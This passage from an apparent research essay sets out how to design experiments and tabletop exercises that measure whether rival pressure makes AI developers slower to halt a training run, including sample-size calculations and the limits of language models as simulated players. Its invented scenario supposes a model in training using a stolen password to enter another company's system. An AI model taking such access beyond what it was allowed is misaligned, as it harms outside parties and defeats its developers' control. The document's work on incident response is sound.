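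No exercise about AI developers has yet supported more than the first kind of claim. Building a record of how well exercises match real conduct will take years, because only a few companies train the most capable models and outsiders learn of only some of their incidents. Organisers could run a controlled comparison without waiting for more incidents, but they would have to be willing to run the same game many times.

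## How an exercise could measure the effect of competitive pressure

No AI exercise with a public record has isolated the effect of competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) came closer, with a paid experiment in which 340 people played online in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The company further ahead at the end won a prize, but each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything.

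The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to how often people chose Unsafe, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Exploratory analysis found that the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 2.4 times higher if the rival had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048), and a simpler version estimated a slight effect in the opposite direction.

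Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show what people would have done without one. An exercise for AI developers could give some participants a rival and others none.

### An illustrative design

In this invented example, each team has five people from an AI developer: an engineer who answers night-time alerts, a security lead, a research manager, a lawyer and an executive who can stop a training run. They learn that a model in training has apparently used a stolen password to enter another company's system. The evidence is incomplete, the run is expensive, and the developer plans to release the model in six weeks.

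A computer randomly picks half of the teams to receive an extra message saying that a rival will release a comparable model first, in ten days. The other teams get a message of the same length about something unrelated, such as an office move, so that the interruption itself can't explain a difference. Staff at a real developer already know they have rivals, so the experiment would measure only the added effect of an imminent rival release. The total effect of competition could be larger.

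Before anyone speaks, each team member privately writes down whether the company would halt the run, how soon, and who would decide. Teams that get the extra message learn about the rival before they write. The organisers can then check whether people foresee how pressure would affect their own company. If most people in both groups predict a halt but the teams facing a rival often continue the run, surveys and written plans are least reliable when a rival is close. Writing down a prediction may make people stick to it, which would hide some of the gap between predictions and decisions, so a gap that appeared anyway would be more convincing.

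The teams then play for three hours. Observers record whether someone orders a halt, how many minutes this takes, and whom the team tells. They need a second session a few days later to record when and on what conditions the team resumes.

Some teams will never halt. Leaving them out when comparing times would undo the random assignment, just as looking only at the SIGNAL games that included conflict would. The analysts should instead count these teams as taking longer than three hours.

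The organisers should also name one main result in advance, in this case whether the team halts. Testing four unrelated results at the usual 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁴). The organisers can still use the other three results for ideas about what to test next.

Reinhardt and colleagues list neutrality among their principles for experimental wargames, meaning that the game shouldn't push players towards a particular answer to the research question. In this exercise, the organisers would avoid telling players that it is about competition. The person who judges from the transcript whether a team halted should use a copy with every mention of the rival removed.

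It also matters whether the rival is ahead or behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two companies whose capabilities can run ahead of safety research. In one pattern of play it examines, the company behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A message that a rival will release first puts players in the position of the company behind, which never pauses in this pattern. The result would therefore not show how a company with a comfortable lead would respond, but a later experiment could give some teams that lead.

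### How many teams it would take

The team should be the unit of analysis, because its members decide together. Counting 230 people in 46 teams as 230 separate decisions would make the result look far more certain than it is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI development races, similarly treats each whole race as one result, because decisions in a race depend on earlier ones. The private predictions can be counted individually, because people write them before talking to each other.

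Suppose 80% of teams halt without the news about the rival and 40% halt with it. The number of teams needed in each condition is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two halting rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the top of the fraction is (1.358 + 0.532)², or 3.57. Dividing by 0.4² gives 22.3, which rounds up to 23 teams per condition.

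| Halting falls from 80% to | Teams per condition | Teams in all | People, at five per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23 | 46 | 230 |
| 50% | 39 | 78 | 390 |
| 60% | 82 | 164 | 820 |
| 70% | 294 | 588 | 2,940 |

These figures are minimums, and a common correction for small samples raises the 23 to about 28. Teams from the same company may also think alike, so if a company supplies four teams, two should go into each condition.

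The 43 Intelligence Rising games, played over almost four years, would fall just short of the 46 teams needed to detect the largest effect in the table. At the same rate, 164 games would take about 15 years. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times in two months, and at that pace 46 runs would take about two years. But four runs are too few to test the effect of a rival. If two teams halted and two didn't, random assignment would put both teams that halted in the same condition one time in three, even if the rival made no difference.

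Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited about this many specialists for *Human vs. Machine*, in which 214 national security experts played a wargame in 48 teams. Finding 230 people with the right jobs at AI developers would be harder, since there are only a few such companies and their senior staff are busy. The exercise would still take much less of the companies' time than a single two-week pause in training.

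A regulator would learn from a clear result that competitive pressure matters, but not whether its effect is small or very large. If 18 of 23 teams halted without the news and 9 of 23 halted with it, the difference would be 39 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 65 points.

### Making the pressure felt

A message about a rival has no real consequences for the players, so they may ignore it. Prizes are the simplest remedy. Fernández Domingos and Han offered a prize worth £2, which may be enough to interest an online participant but wouldn't interest an executive. AI researchers might care more about winning a week of scarce computing time for their own projects.

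However, the choice of prizes largely determines the result. In the version of that online race with a 90% maximum risk, played over nine rounds (the expected length), a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn an average of 6.8 units of the game's currency by always choosing Unsafe and 5.4 by always choosing Safe. Against a rival who always chose Safe, the averages were about 12 for Unsafe and 59 for Safe. Matching the rival would earn more in both cases, so it is unsurprising that people tended to copy each other. Researchers who use prizes should report the result as a response to those particular prizes, and ideally repeat the exercise with larger and smaller ones.

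A live rival team would probably feel more urgent than a message. The exercise would need 69 teams if the 23 teams in the rival condition each faced another team and the other 23 played alone. The organisers would also lose some control, because a rival team that halted would remove the pressure they wanted to study. They could limit this by scripting the rival's announcement and letting people play the rival only afterwards.

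Real chief executives would bring the most relevant judgement, but there are far too few of them for 46 teams. They could instead listen to each team explain its decision the next day. An engineer who had to tell their company's real chief executive why the launch should be delayed would have something real to lose. All the teams would need to expect this meeting, or its effect could not be separated from the rival's effect. A few separate games with real leadership teams could also show whether their reasoning differed obviously from that of the staff standing in for them.

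### What unannounced drills could add

An unannounced drill can use pressure that already exists. A developer could pick dates at random over a year and set off a convincing fake alert on each one. Some alerts would arrive in quiet weeks and others just after a rival announced a product. Observers would record how long the engineer took to tell someone with the authority to stop the run, and the drill would end before anyone stopped the run.

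This comparison would be weaker than the experiment, because nobody can assign a rival's launches at random. A rival's launch may come when the developer's own staff are rushing to finish a product, so a slow response could result from tiredness. Staff would also start to suspect that alerts were drills, which is dangerous when an alert is real, so a handful of drills a year is probably the practical limit.

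The drills would be more useful for checking the experiment. If teams in the exercise took ten minutes to reach the executive but engineers in the drills took an hour, outsiders should be sceptical of the exercise's timings, though the difference between its two conditions might still be informative.

### Measures that others have proposed

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes exercises to test an early warning system for AI developers, modelled on banking regulation. The scenarios include an insider stealing from a developer through its internal AI agent and an attacker corrupting the software used for training. The exercises would measure:

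- time to triage, which is how long it takes to judge how serious a report is and send it to the right people;
- mitigation uptake, or how far organisations adopt the recommended fixes;
- dwell time, or how long a compromise lasts before someone ends it;
- the quality of disclosure.

Mehta has not run these exercises. The times are easy to record, but none of the four measures shows whether a developer gave up anything for safety. A developer could assess a report within minutes, disclose it honestly and keep training. An exercise should therefore also record whether the developer decides to halt training.

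Judges need a scoring sheet to measure the quality of disclosure. For example, they could give a team one point each for telling the affected company within an hour, saying that its own model was responsible, and admitting what it didn't yet know. They would compare each statement with the facts the team had at the time, so that a team doesn't lose points for omitting something it hadn't learned.

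*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a tabletop exercise on organised disinformation in which participants rate the severity of the situation and their own confidence at every stage, and say what evidence would change their minds. Adding these questions to an exercise on competitive pressure would help explain why a team facing a rival kept training. If its members rated the same evidence as less serious than the other teams did, competition may have affected their judgement. If they rated it as equally serious, they knowingly accepted the risk. Clearer evidence or an outside assessor might help in the first case, but the second would call for a rule that also stopped the rival.

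Mehta also suggests comparing teams that use the new system with teams that respond as they do now. The same approach could test whether written response plans help, by giving a playbook to a random half of the teams. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, as they disclose.

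### Language models as cheap players

Language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots, could play hundreds of games overnight for much less than it costs to gather 230 people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues tested them as substitutes by having three OpenAI models simulate teams in the wargame their experts had played, about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only ten and nine actions, so better models were not necessarily better substitutes for people.

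The simulated discussions were less convincing. Team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the teams did. This would be a serious flaw in an exercise about AI companies, where the decision might depend on whether the security lead is willing to argue with the executive.

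All three models are now old, but studies of newer ones have found other problems. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It was also far more aggressive when there was a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain some of the change. Adding a deadline to a random half of otherwise identical games would have shown how much of the change the deadline caused.

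No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Models might behave differently in a scenario about an AI incident, but if they were as unlikely to back down, they would be poor stand-ins for people deciding whether to stop a training run.

Newer models can also play worse than people. *Not Yet* (2026) reports on a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests. The models produced plausible strategies, but people beat them because the models were worse at predicting what their opponents would do. An exercise about a rival's next move depends heavily on that skill.

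### Why matching people once is not enough

Pham and colleagues had seven models play the race that two of them, Fernández Domingos and Han, had run with people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% to 83%, and GPT-5.4-nano came closest at 54%. Someone looking only at these averages might have chosen that model as a substitute for people.

GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average but reached it differently. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people did, whereas no single factor strongly predicted the model's choices. If the rivals had behaved differently, people's choices would probably have changed in ways that the model's would not have. An experiment on competitive pressure changes how rivals behave, so the matching average is weak evidence that the model would respond as people do.

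The models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two. In the illustrative exercise, a model this uniform might halt in every game or in none. The news about a rival would then appear to have no effect, even if it would sway many real teams.

A model may be unable to follow the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but researchers should check that a model can follow the game before interpreting its choices.

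*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why success in one setting can't guarantee accuracy in another. It cites a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulated experiment could therefore easily suggest that competition makes companies reckless when real staff would have ignored it. Models also tend to exaggerate the size of effects.

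Hullman and colleagues also warn that models may reproduce results they have memorised. A model trained on news from 2026 might order a two-week pause because its training data included reports that OpenAI had ordered one. A model could also be playing the company that built it, or that company's closest rival, and its training might influence how it portrayed either one.

Models are still useful for preparing an exercise. Organisers could run the scenario through a model a hundred times to find confusing instructions, or to check whether the incident is so severe that every team would halt with or without a rival. They would then test the improved version on people.

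Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data, a method Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. Suppose news of a rival reduces the halting rate by 50 percentage points in 1,000 simulated teams. The researchers also simulate each of their 46 human teams, and the rate falls by 55 points in those simulations but by only 35 in the real teams. The simulated effect is 20 points too large, so the corrected estimate is 50 − 20 = 30 points.

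This method can avoid bias if its assumptions hold, but it adds much precision only when the model can predict which teams will halt. All the teams in a condition would face the same incident, so the model would have to predict how the teams differ based on the characteristics of their members. Lamparth and colleagues' models ignored that information. Unless newer models are much better at using it, simulated teams would only slightly reduce the number of human teams needed.
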